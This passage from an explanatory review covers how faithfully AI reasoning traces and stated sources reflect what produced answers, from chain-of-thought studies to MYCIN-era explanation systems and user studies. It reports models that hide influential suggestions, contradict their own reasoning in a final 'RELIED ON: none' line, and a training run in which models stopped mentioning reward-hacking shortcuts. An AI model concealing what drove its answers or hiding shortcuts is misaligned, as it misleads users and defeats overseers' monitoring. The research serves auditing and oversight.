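| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
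| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of non-influential suggestions that it did not credit. A model that always writes "none", always credits the user, or guesses at random scores 0.50.

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited influential suggestions far more often, but it credited suggestions that made no difference at almost the same rate. GPT-5.5 had the best score, but only about one in six of the suggestions it credited had mattered, because non-influential suggestions were much more common in this test.

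When the final line credited nothing, the researchers checked the rest of the model's response for an admission of the influence and found one in at most 3% of influential cases.

A model's accuracy also depends on where the information appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of influential user suggestions. When the researchers put an "answer key" in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message, it credited 92% of the influential keys and none of the others. When a neutral note there gave the answer instead, it credited 100% of the influential notes and 96% of the others. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that accurately credits one kind of information will do the same for another.

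Explaining the criterion more carefully doesn't seem to be enough. Zhou and colleagues told three smaller open models to name a piece of information only if their answer would have been different without it. With this instruction, Qwen3-14B credited 97% of the suggestions that influenced its answers on the main test set, but also 46% of those that didn't. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than with the ordinary instruction.

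### Training a model to report what it relied on

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of training the open model Qwen3-8B to report whether a suggestion influenced its answer, using examples labelled by the removal test. In one, they inserted the sentence "The user suggested X, and that suggestion is shaping my answer here" into the reasoning whenever a suggestion had been influential. After this training, the model's reasoning distinguished influential suggestions from others with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. But its final line, the part a user would see, scored 0.50 because it never credited an influential suggestion.

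The training might have taught the model to write "none" in its final line, because the training examples still contained the model's original final lines, and 59% of the examples with an influential suggestion ended in "none". To test this, the researchers repeated the training without letting the model learn from that line. The model then acknowledged 77% of influential suggestions in its reasoning, but its final line credited none of the 52 in the test.

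That rules out one cause, but the experiments don't establish the actual cause. A plausible explanation is that nothing in the training required the final line to agree with the reasoning, so the model learned to write an admission in one place rather than to report its influences generally. The reasoning and the final line disagree in other responses too. In the Castro case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had relied on the tag, then ended its answer with "RELIED ON: none".

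The other version, called CREDIT, trains the final line directly. The model answers a question, the removal test determines whether the information influenced the answer, and a program replaces the final line with a correct one. If the user's suggestion influenced the answer, the new line names it and adds, "I would not have given this answer without it." The model then trains on its own responses with the corrected lines, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

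On a test set of 105 questions, training on the corrected lines raised the balanced accuracy of four small open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50. So the improvement came from the labels, and practice at writing the line was not enough. On the larger question set used for the leading models, the four trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81.

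These scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without using a model. The rule works because a model seldom gives a particular wrong answer unless someone has suggested it. The harder cases are answers that match the suggestion, where the user can't tell whether the model agreed with the suggestion or copied it. On these, the rule is no better than chance. In the larger question set, the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75 on such answers, while the leading models scored 0.50 to 0.66. This is a real gain, but a user would still get many wrong reports.

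The training needs varied examples. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting its use of search results. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on four kinds of information improved reporting for all four and for some other kinds, but made almost no difference for notes in the system prompt.

CREDIT also does not remove the influence. Wrong suggestions turned 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers into wrong ones before the training and 18% after. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could reverse the labels to train a model to conceal what influenced it.

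### What the removal test misses

Removing a premise shows whether the answer depends on it, which is a narrower question than whether the system used it. A premise that only reinforced the answer counts as non-influential. For example, all five of the pharmacy's premises about propranolol would count as non-influential, because either route to a review is enough without the other.

Zhou and colleagues found a case where a language model didn't recognise a phrase in the question and decided in its reasoning to trust a search result. Without the search result, the model gave the same answer three times out of four, so the search result was labelled "non-influential". The label describes what the model usually does, and this response may have been an exception.

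Removing several premises together would reveal the two routes, but the number of runs grows quickly. With four repeat answers for each removal, testing five premises one at a time takes 20 extra runs, and testing every combination takes 124. A quick check of one premise can use one extra answer instead of four. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a single answer reproduces their four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is optimistic because that answer was one of the four.

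Some information is also hard to remove without changing the task. Deleting a user's guess leaves the question intact, but deleting a tool's output halfway through a long task may change what the model has to do. A customer who receives one answer usually cannot run the test, so it is mainly a method for auditors.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Earlier experiments used the same comparison to check a model's written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

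Those models are nearly two years old. The October 2026 results don't show whether models' reasoning now reveals more about what produced their answers, because the companies hide the full reasoning and Zhou and colleagues could judge only the text they received.

Training can make a model's written reasoning reveal more of what influenced its answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the training favours rewrites that lead to a correct prediction.

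For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this added about 35 points to a score that combines catching influential cues with avoiding false alarms. But the gain was only 2 points when the second model had to predict answers to related questions with no cue, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The benefit also didn't extend to cues against an answer, so the model seems to have learned mainly to report the influence of cues that favor one.

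Training can also remove such admissions from a model's reasoning. Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa describe the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During training, shortcut-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

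In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, it is a strong reason not to penalize a model for what it admits in its trace. CREDIT and the method of Hase and Potts avoid the problem by comparing the admission with the model's behaviour. They correct missing admissions as well as false ones, so the model gains nothing by failing to mention information that affected its answer.

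### Redacting the passages that a step cites

A long answer may cite a different passage for each of its steps. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, ask a model for a trace in which every step has a claim, the labels of the passages it cites, and optionally a confidence. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the cited passages establish the claim. The researchers then replace the text of those passages with "REDACTED", keep the labels, and have the verifier estimate the probability again.

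Suppose a step claims with a confidence of 0.9 that propranolol is an asthma risk and cites P1 and P2. The verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when it can read both premises and 0.05 when it can't. The method measures how far apart two probabilities a and b are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(a, b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The stated confidence requires D(0.9, 0.05) = 3.43 bits of evidence, but the cited premises supply only D(0.8, 0.05) = 2.75 bits. The step is therefore "under-budget", meaning that the premises don't justify the stated confidence.

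On artificial memory tasks, the check was good at finding errors. Mistral 7B answered 87% of the longest tasks correctly. Answers that passed the check were right 99.5% of the time, compared with 64% for flagged answers. On reading-comprehension questions, with a different model, passing answers were right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with about 60% for flagged answers. But at most about a quarter of the answers passed, so in the standard version of the test, nearly three-quarters of the correct answers were flagged.

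The redacted score, 0.05, doesn't affect the verdict as long as it is lower than the other two numbers. D(a, b) rises with a once a is larger than b, so the comparison reduces to whether the score with the premises, 0.8, is at least 0.9. Suppose the verifier already knows about beta-blockers and gives the claim 0.85 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The step passes because 0.92 is more than 0.9, even though the premises barely changed the score. To find out whether the cited text made a difference, an auditor should compare 0.85 with 0.92 directly.

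Even a large drop would show only that the verifier needed the passage. The model that wrote the answer might have reached it some other way and looked for a supporting passage afterwards. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a trace made up after the fact could pass their check. Testing the original model would require redacting the passage from its prompt and having it answer again.

### Planting a flawed argument

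Experimenters can also test written reasoning by altering it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, so that the model continues as if it had written the argument itself, and then compares the new response with the original. The study tested twelve open models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, programming and law.

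Suppose a maths problem has the answer 36 and the planted argument contains an error that leads to 42. A model that relies on its reasoning might follow the argument to 42, or it might find the error and explain the correction. In a silent correction, the model continues from the flawed argument but answers 36 without comment. Its written reasoning supports 42, so something else produced the answer.

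Han and colleagues call a model's reasoning faithful if both responses are coherent and the planted argument changes either the reasoning or the answer. A response can change position and still be coherent if the model points out what was wrong. They count only problems where the planted argument opposes the model's original position. Of the results, 49.7% were unfaithful, and the faithful share ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B.

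It was lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal decisions (70%). The researchers suggest that in maths and code a model has to correct any mistake to finish the problem, which creates more occasions for unstated corrections. In law there are often several defensible arguments.

Faithfulness also varied with the type of training. Two model families had versions trained on worked examples and versions then trained further with rewards based mainly on correct final answers and formatting. These rewards don't require the reasoning to lead to the answer. The further training lowered the faithful share from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. Across models and tasks, accuracy did not predict faithfulness after the researchers controlled for differences between models and between tasks.

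The definition is too strict in one respect, because it counts a model as unfaithful if it openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original reasoning and answer, since neither has changed. Many readers would consider that an exemplary response. This doesn't explain most of the failures, which mainly came from breaks in coherence after the planted argument, but it makes the 49.7% hard to interpret as a rate of misleading traces. The model also might never have written the planted text itself, and may treat that text differently from its own arguments.

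### Looking for premises inside the network

Researchers can't delete a premise from the prompt if the model learned it in training. For example, the question "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is?" doesn't say that Dallas is in Texas. To test whether the model used such a premise, researchers have to look inside the network.

Anthropic's researchers did this for the Dallas question in 2025 with attribution graphs. They first trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. For one prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph resembles an inference trace, with arrows from Dallas to Texas and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. A graph like this is only a hypothesis about the model until an experiment,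 such as the swap of Texas for California, confirms it.

According to Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. A trace of even this simple answer would therefore have been incomplete if it listed only the two-step route through Texas.

The method is slow and incomplete, and the researchers said they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For now, attribution graphs are better suited to investigating a few important answers than to checking every answer a system gives.

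Finding a piece of information inside a network doesn't show that the network used it either. Karim and colleagues gave small models prompts that assign one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, separated by filler text, and then ask for KEY1. With 256 tokens (short chunks of text) of filler, Qwen2.5-3B usually got it wrong. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the correct word from the values in the model's final layer. When the model chose the wrong word, the classifier found the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

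The correct premise was therefore often present in the network while the answer came from something else. An auditor who relied on the classifier alone would have listed the wrong premise. To find out which parts of the network affected the answer, Karim and colleagues copied internal values from a successful run into a failed one. Late attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, tended to restore the right word, while nearby processing layers tended to spoil it. Like the replacement of Texas, this is a version of the removal test done inside the model. It requires the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

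### Traces that are faithful by construction

A rule engine shouldn't need these experiments for its own steps, because it can log them as it performs them. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) applies this idea to maths problems written in ordinary English. A program recognises the type of problem and selects one of 5,741 solution methods. For many problems, a language model then rewrites the question in a narrow format. After that, ordinary code calculates the answer and lists its steps, and another program turns the list into readable text.

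One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are adjacent. The language model writes only that there are 7 people and 3 of them must stay apart. The code seats the other four in 3! = 6 ways, which leaves four gaps. It then places the three people in different gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways and multiplies to get 144. The program that writes the explanation has no access to the problem and contains no language model, so it can't invent a more persuasive argument. If the code applied a known formula in one step, the explanation is one line.

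On 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, the system answered 4,780 correctly, declined 220 and got none wrong. Bruno designed the solution methods with these problems in mind, so the result doesn't predict how well the system would do on unfamiliar ones. It does show that a system can give thousands of correct answers with explanations that no language model wrote.

The guarantee holds only if the code that produces the answer also writes the record. Moxia can also state a derivation as a theorem for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, using additional code for each type of problem. When Bruno first checked the theorems attached to the MATH answers, seven failed, although the answers they accompanied were correct. Two of the seven were false statements, one because it was missing a coefficient and the other because it used a vector taken from the wrong place. He repaired or withdrew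 all seven, but the failures show that a system can calculate correctly and still produce a false record if different code writes it. An auditor should therefore find out whether the trace is a log of the calculation or the output of a second program.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the premises that a language model supplies. If a model reads "17 minutes late" in Maya's claim as "70 minutes late", the railway's program will derive a mistaken refund from the wrong number, and its trace will accurately show how it did so. The Lean theorems don't help, because they take the model's version of the problem as given.

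Bruno explains that when the model writes a plausible but wrong version of a word problem, the code solves it "faithfully and wrongly". This happens often when the problems are unfamiliar. On grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 929 of Moxia's 1,100 answers were right (84.5%), compared with 630 of 921 (68.4%) on a version with harder numbers. Bruno used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the solver still couldn't detect the ones that remained.

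The removal test can help check how the model prepares premises. An auditor could delete the sentence about the arrival time from Maya's claim and have the model prepare the premises again. If "Maya's train arrived 70 minutes late" still appears, the model didn't get it from that sentence. If it disappears, the premise depends on the sentence, but the auditor still has to read the sentence to check whether the model copied it correctly.

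A language model can also break the connection between the premises and the explanation by rewording a finished trace. Moxia avoids this, so its results don't show how often it would happen. Suppose the pharmacy asks a model to make the propranolol trace easier to read, and it writes, "Propranolol can narrow the airways, so a pharmacist must check this prescription." The sentence is medically reasonable, but it leaves out the review list, which supplied most of the evidence, and adds a mechanism that isn't in any of the premises. A patient might then expect any drug that doesn't narrow the airways to be approved without a review. If the pharmacy wants the friendlier version, it should attach the engine's records so that someone can compare the two.

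## Studies of whether a trace helps people understand an answer

People can use an engine's records to check an answer only if they can follow those records. The builders of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, expected doctors to distrust advice without reasons. So they gave users commands for exploring the program's chain of rules while it was still running.

### Asking MYCIN how and why

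*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes MYCIN's two main explanation commands, WHY and HOW. MYCIN worked backward from its goals and often had to ask the doctor for the facts it needed about the patient.

In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was evaluating and explained that the answer would help determine the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions already held. If the infection had not come from the hospital, the rule would give strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the higher-level goal, which was to use the category to identify the organism.

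MYCIN's HOW command traced a conclusion back through the reasoning that led to it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it named the rule it had used. When the doctor asked about the result of a laboratory stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. The chain ended there because the stain result was a given premise.

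People often need both the WHY and HOW commands. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a user who enters WHY when a program asks for the position of a light switch. The program displays a rule about whether a wire is live. The user accepts the rule but doubts another of its conditions, which the program has recorded as proved, so she uses HOW to inspect its proof.

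MYCIN could also answer some "why not" questions. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have led to that conclusion and found only Rule 33, which required a round organism. MYCIN had already recorded the organism as rod-shaped. It could answer because it kept a history tree, which was fuller than an ordinary trace and listed each goal, the rules it had tried and the reason for each failure.

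### Rules without reasons

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he writes that he was surprised by how little the explanation commands could do for a student.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A trace can show that MYCIN applied this rule because the patient was five. The reason for the rule is that the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The trace can't show this because nobody had put it into the program, which gave the right advice without it.

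The order of the questions was just as hard to explain. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, because the people who wrote them assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but the rules didn't state this assumption. The order of the rules often had no medical basis. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which reflected when people had entered them. A student who wanted to know why the program considered alcoholism before steroids would have learned only that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543.

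This is a case report by someone who worked on both programs, and it doesn't measure how much students learned. It is still convincing, because anyone who reads the tetracycline rule can see that it leaves out the reason.

Filling the gap is hard. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or they produced reasons so slowly that they clearly weren't recalling steps they normally took. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, and a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the chemistry of bonding.

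Clancey's solution was to end the explanation at something the reader already understands. Most people are satisfied once they hear about the blackened teeth, since they know why that is bad. He describes a demonstration program that related the evidence in MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that drinking can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

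### Recording the reasons as well

William Swartout had the same difficulty with a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) sorts their questions into those about the program's method, those asking for a justification, and those about the meaning of a term, such as whether abnormal but steady kidney function counts as "stable". The program could answer only the first kind. Its traces also described its internal bookkeeping in as much detail as its medical steps, which was likely to confuse a doctor.

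Swartout's argument was that the missing reasons had existed once, in the head of the programmer, and that the program ran perfectly well without them, much as a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder does. So he built XPLAIN, a system that writes the advice program itself and keeps a record of how it did so. It starts from two stores of knowledge:

- **Facts about causes:** for example, low potassium makes the heart more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm, and so does digitalis.
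- **General principles of treatment:** for example, if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effect, reduce the dose.

XPLAIN matches the principle to the facts, writes a step that checks the patient's potassium and lowers the dose if potassium is low, and keeps the principle and the facts attached to that step. When a user asks why the program requires the potassium level, XPLAIN can explain the danger instead of just naming the program's current goal. If the next question is about calcium, it gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium. It also labels the bookkeeping steps so that it can leave them out of its explanations.

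This shows that a system can record justifications as well as steps, at least in a narrow field where someone is willing to write down the causes and principles. Clancey took a related approach to strategy in a later program, Neomycin, where he moved the ordering of questions out of the medical rules and into separate rules that people could inspect.

A recorded reason can be wrong even when the rule it supports is right. Medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. The link is real, but research has discredited this explanation. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) abandons the idea that a justification objectively records why a rule is correct, because people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He recommends recording what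 was wrong with the previous version of the model and how people had been using it.

### Four outcomes that studies can measure

MYCIN's developers wanted doctors to accept its advice. Acceptance is easy to measure, but it can rise because an explanation helps people or because it merely impresses them. To tell which, researchers need to separate four outcomes:

1. The reader likes the explanation.
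2. She understands how the system reached its answer.
3. She notices when the answer is wrong.
4. She relies on the system more than it deserves.

Some invented figures show how these can diverge. Suppose pharmacists review 100 answers from the pharmacy's program, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
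| Wrong answers rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Answers accepted in total | 80 | 94 |
| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 82 |

With the trace, the pharmacists accept 16 wrong answers instead of 10. They also accept more answers overall and make slightly more correct decisions, so reporting only these totals would make the trace look successful. If a wrong answer can kill someone and a needless rejection only requires a phone call, the pharmacy should not show them the trace in this form.

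*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) measured how explanations affected users' acceptance of a system's conclusions. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three types of explanation: trace, justification and strategy. In the pharmacy example, a trace would list the steps from propranolol to a review. A justification would give the reason behind a premise, for instance that beta-blockers can narrow the airways. A strategy explanation would describe the plan, such as looking for dangerous drugs before checking doses.

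Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that people want reasons as well as steps. It is also a little worrying, because Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer does the most damage there.

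Language models make this worse because they can write a plausible justification for almost anything. When Ye and Johnson ran their experiment, a person had to write such justifications or supply the knowledge behind them.

### What people like and what they understand

Raw traces are often too long for people to like. FRANK, a program that answers questions using online data, produces traces of several hundred lines. In *Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System*, Nuamah and Bundy (2020) say that ordinary users wouldn't understand them. They let the user pick any point in the reasoning and choose how many levels above and below it to explain, but did not test whether people prefer this.

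Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, did test how much of a trace people want. Their explanations came from a reasoner that detects events such as illegal fishing, and they shortened them with three filters:

- The first removes trivial logic, such as joining two facts with "and" or repeating a fact that the user supplied.
- The second removes the general rules that connect facts to conclusions.
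- The third removes background knowledge.

In Maya's trace, the first filter would delete step D, which only joins the two debts. The second filter would delete the policy that counts an arrival more than an hour late as a major delay.

The researchers recruited 123 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used the answers of 111. Each person saw six predictions about shipping or the weather, each with a shorter and a longer explanation, and rated both explanations for qualities such as detail, completeness and trustworthiness. They generally preferred the longer one, but their ratings of the full trace and the first filter's output did not differ significantly. Of those who compared the two, 65% said the full trace told them nothing more, and many found it repetitive.

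People mostly wanted to keep the general rules, which appeared as footnotes and helped them connect the facts. They disagreed about background knowledge. Some were glad to learn about humidity in an explanation of thunderstorm asthma, but others saw no use in being told that 35 degrees is more than 24.

That last complaint suggests that readers want less detail than checkers need. A strict checker rejects Maya's step A unless the record states that 70 minutes is more than an hour, but Blom's participants would probably find that line insulting. The obvious solution is to store the full trace and show readers a filtered version that they can expand.

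Blom and colleagues also had five people with a defence background do the shipping part of their study. They too disliked repetition and trivial steps. Most used the footnotes to confirm what they already believed, but one learned from a footnote that the technical definition of illegal fishing "needn't involve any actual fish". The conclusion made no sense without that definition. A filter that hid rules from experts, on the assumption that they already know them, would have removed the definition this expert needed.

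The researchers acknowledge that these ratings all measure preferences, not whether the explanations help anyone make a decision. People did rate whether they understood why the system had made its prediction, but they could feel that they understood without actually understanding.

#### Trees, lists and text

A trace can be shown as a tree, a list or a paragraph, and which is easiest to read may depend on the trace's shape. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) uses several measures of shape, including "bushiness", which is the number of statements in the proof tree divided by its number of levels. A proof in a straight line scores 1, and a full binary tree with five levels scores 6.2 (31/5). Maya's trace scores 2.75 (11/4) if the tree repeats the branch that establishes her major delay. A bushy proof needs a wide screen when drawn as a tree and has related statements far apart when written as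 a list.

People who work with such proofs don't agree on which is best. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often use description logics. Each participant generated two proofs of the same conclusion by different methods and compared them. In one task they favoured shorter proofs with simpler statements and steps, but their answers varied enough that the researchers concluded the best method is often subjective.

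*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and Hirsch, reports a series of studies that looked for firmer evidence about which displays are useful. The studies compared trees with text and also varied the length and interactivity of the proofs and the shape of the formulas. According to the abstract, the results did not support the main hypothesis.

*STL* (2023) compared three ways of showing people statements in a formal logic used to check that systems behave as they should: raw formulas, text and trees. Afterwards, participants tended to say they preferred the text, although they had performed no better with it than with the other formats. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest. The experiment used single formal statements, not traces, but a designer who chose a display for traces by asking people which they liked could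 easily pick one that works no better than the others.

Testing understanding requires questions with right and wrong answers. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) is a good model. Sixteen people, nearly all of whom had taken a course in proofs, worked through one proof with an interactive tool and another as ordinary text with a chatbot to help. They answered questions about which steps depend on which, whether a premise is necessary, and what strategy several related proofs share. Someone could similarly ask Maya whether she would still get the taxi fare if she had paid in cash, or if her train had been 50 minutes late.

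### Catching mistakes

Swartout thought that explanations would help people notice when a program was working outside its field. This is plausible, since a doctor who sees an adult dosing rule in a trace about a baby will probably stop. But she has to read the trace closely enough to notice the rule, and she has more reason to do so if she already doubts the answer.

For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted omissions, contradictions or invented material in a model's written reasoning about 400 moral scenarios and showed it to readers. Readers often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with the verdict. When they failed to notice an omission, their agreement and trust stayed high.

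Omissions are the hardest faults to find in a trace, because every remaining step can still be valid. This experiment suggests that readers don't compensate by looking for what is missing. If the railway's program pays only members of its loyalty scheme and the trace never mentions membership, a passenger who is pleased with the decision is unlikely to look for the missing condition. The study is strong evidence about flawed reasoning on moral questions, where people bring their own opinions and there may be no agreed right answer. Readers might do better at checking a dosage, which they can compare with a reference book.

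A trace can also help readers only if they look at it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine users chosen for their experience with reasoning models. Eight said that they reviewed the models' reasoning "sometimes" or "often". Ordinary users probably do so less. The participants also had to find the errors in a sample of reasoning and identify their causes. The purpose was to learn what such users need from a tool, and nine people are too few to estimate how many errors readers miss.

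Training might help. In 1993, Clancey wrote that he should have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why. This would have taught them the limits of the program's knowledge and given them practice in reading a trace skeptically, which few of these experiments ask anyone to do.

#### Why short experiments may mislead

The participants in these studies had little to lose. The online workers in Blom's study played an analyst making a critical decision, earned $14 an hour whatever they decided, and took 20 minutes on average for the whole task. A doctor who follows a program's advice is legally responsible for the treatment, and Maya loses money if the railway is wrong. High stakes might make people read more carefully than the experiments suggest. But a pharmacist with 200 prescriptions to fill before closing has less time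 for each trace than a volunteer in a laboratory.

A half-hour session can't show whether people keep reading traces over time. Someone who has read 100 traces and found nothing wrong may stop reading them, and then traces no longer protect her from a wrong answer. Such a session also can't show whether people would cope with traces as long as FRANK's, because experimenters choose examples that fit on a page.

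A better test would follow people in their own jobs for months, include a known number of wrong answers under safe conditions, and count separately how many right answers people reject and how many wrong ones they accept. That would be expensive, and in medicine it would need careful safeguards. Without such a test, ratings and laboratory results are a weak basis for claiming that a trace lets people oversee a system.

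### Why this and not that?

A shorter explanation might be easier to check if it leaves out the right things. One way to decide what to leave out is to ask what the reader is comparing the answer with. For example, which part of the trace explains why Maya got her money depends on the comparison. If she is comparing herself with Tom, whose train was 50 minutes late, it is the length of her delay. If she wonders why she got money and not a voucher, it is the policy in statement 3.

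Rörbeck (2022), in *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, writes that part of the purpose of explanation is to let outsiders investigate why some things happened and not others. Some evidence suggests that people use explanations this way. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, recorded what people said as they worked with a program for financial analysis. Participants asked for explanations when something looked anomalous and they had trouble making sense of it. An anomaly is a departure from what someone expected, so asking about one amounts to asking why this result occurred and not the expected one.

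If people use commands like WHY and HOW only when something looks odd, they won't use them on a wrong answer that looks normal.

#### Comparing two cases

A reasoner can answer such questions by running the same rules on two cases. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, built an explainer that does this, mainly for the people who write and correct the rules. Their example is a lender that looks at credit scores and at the share of income that goes on debt:

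| | Credit score | Monthly debt | Monthly income | Debt share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 680 | $2,000 | $5,000 | 0.40 | refused, debt share too high |
| Beth | 605 | $1,500 | $5,000 | 0.30 | refused, credit score too low |
| Charlie | 700 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 0.20 | eligible |

To explain why Alex was refused and Charlie wasn't, the explainer derives everything it can about each of them, then lists their similarities and differences. They have the same income but differ in debt, debt share, credit score and outcome.

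This is much shorter than two full traces, but it contains a misleading detail. The rule used to refuse Alex depends only on his debt share, so his credit score was apparently good enough. The explainer lists the score because 680 and 700 differ. Alex might spend a year improving his score and still be refused.

The reasoner could fix this by checking each condition in the trace of Charlie's eligibility against Alex's facts, much as MYCIN checked the conditions of Rule 33. It would report only the conditions that Alex fails, in this case the debt share.

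The explainer also suggests what would have to change for Alex to qualify. It finds the most similar eligible applicant, Charlie, and again lists the differences. The rule excludes people only when their debt share exceeds 0.349999, so with his income Alex needs to cut his monthly payments by a little over $250, to just below $1,750. The comparison with Charlie doesn't show this threshold, so Alex could conclude that he has to halve his payments to $1,000.

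Seneviratne and colleagues have not yet tested their explanations on users, but they list such studies as future work. Those studies could usefully measure whether people act correctly on a comparison as well as whether they find it clear.

Comparisons also need to cover every rule that could produce the result. Suppose Dana has Alex's debts and Beth's credit score, so two separate rules each disqualify her. If the explanation mentions only that her debt share is too high, she may pay off her debts, apply again and be refused for her credit score.

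## Audits of answers in working systems

Dana has to rely on the explanation the lender gives her, but an auditor can ask for the records behind it. Suppose a doctor complains that the pharmacy's program requires a review whenever he prescribes propranolol to someone with asthma. The program reached this answer in two ways, from the premises about asthma risk (P1, P2 and P3) and from those about the pharmacy's review list (L1 and L2). The doctor objects to P2, the premise that beta-blockers are an asthma risk, because he thinks most of them are safe enough.

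### Auditing the propranolol answer

The auditor first confirms that the record is the one the program wrote at the time and that nobody has changed it since. A hash can help with this. It is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. If the pharmacy's system sends each record's hash to an outside body as soon as it answers, the auditor can compute the hash again and compare the two. A hash kept only on the pharmacy's own server is weaker evidence, because whoever alters the record can replace the hash too.

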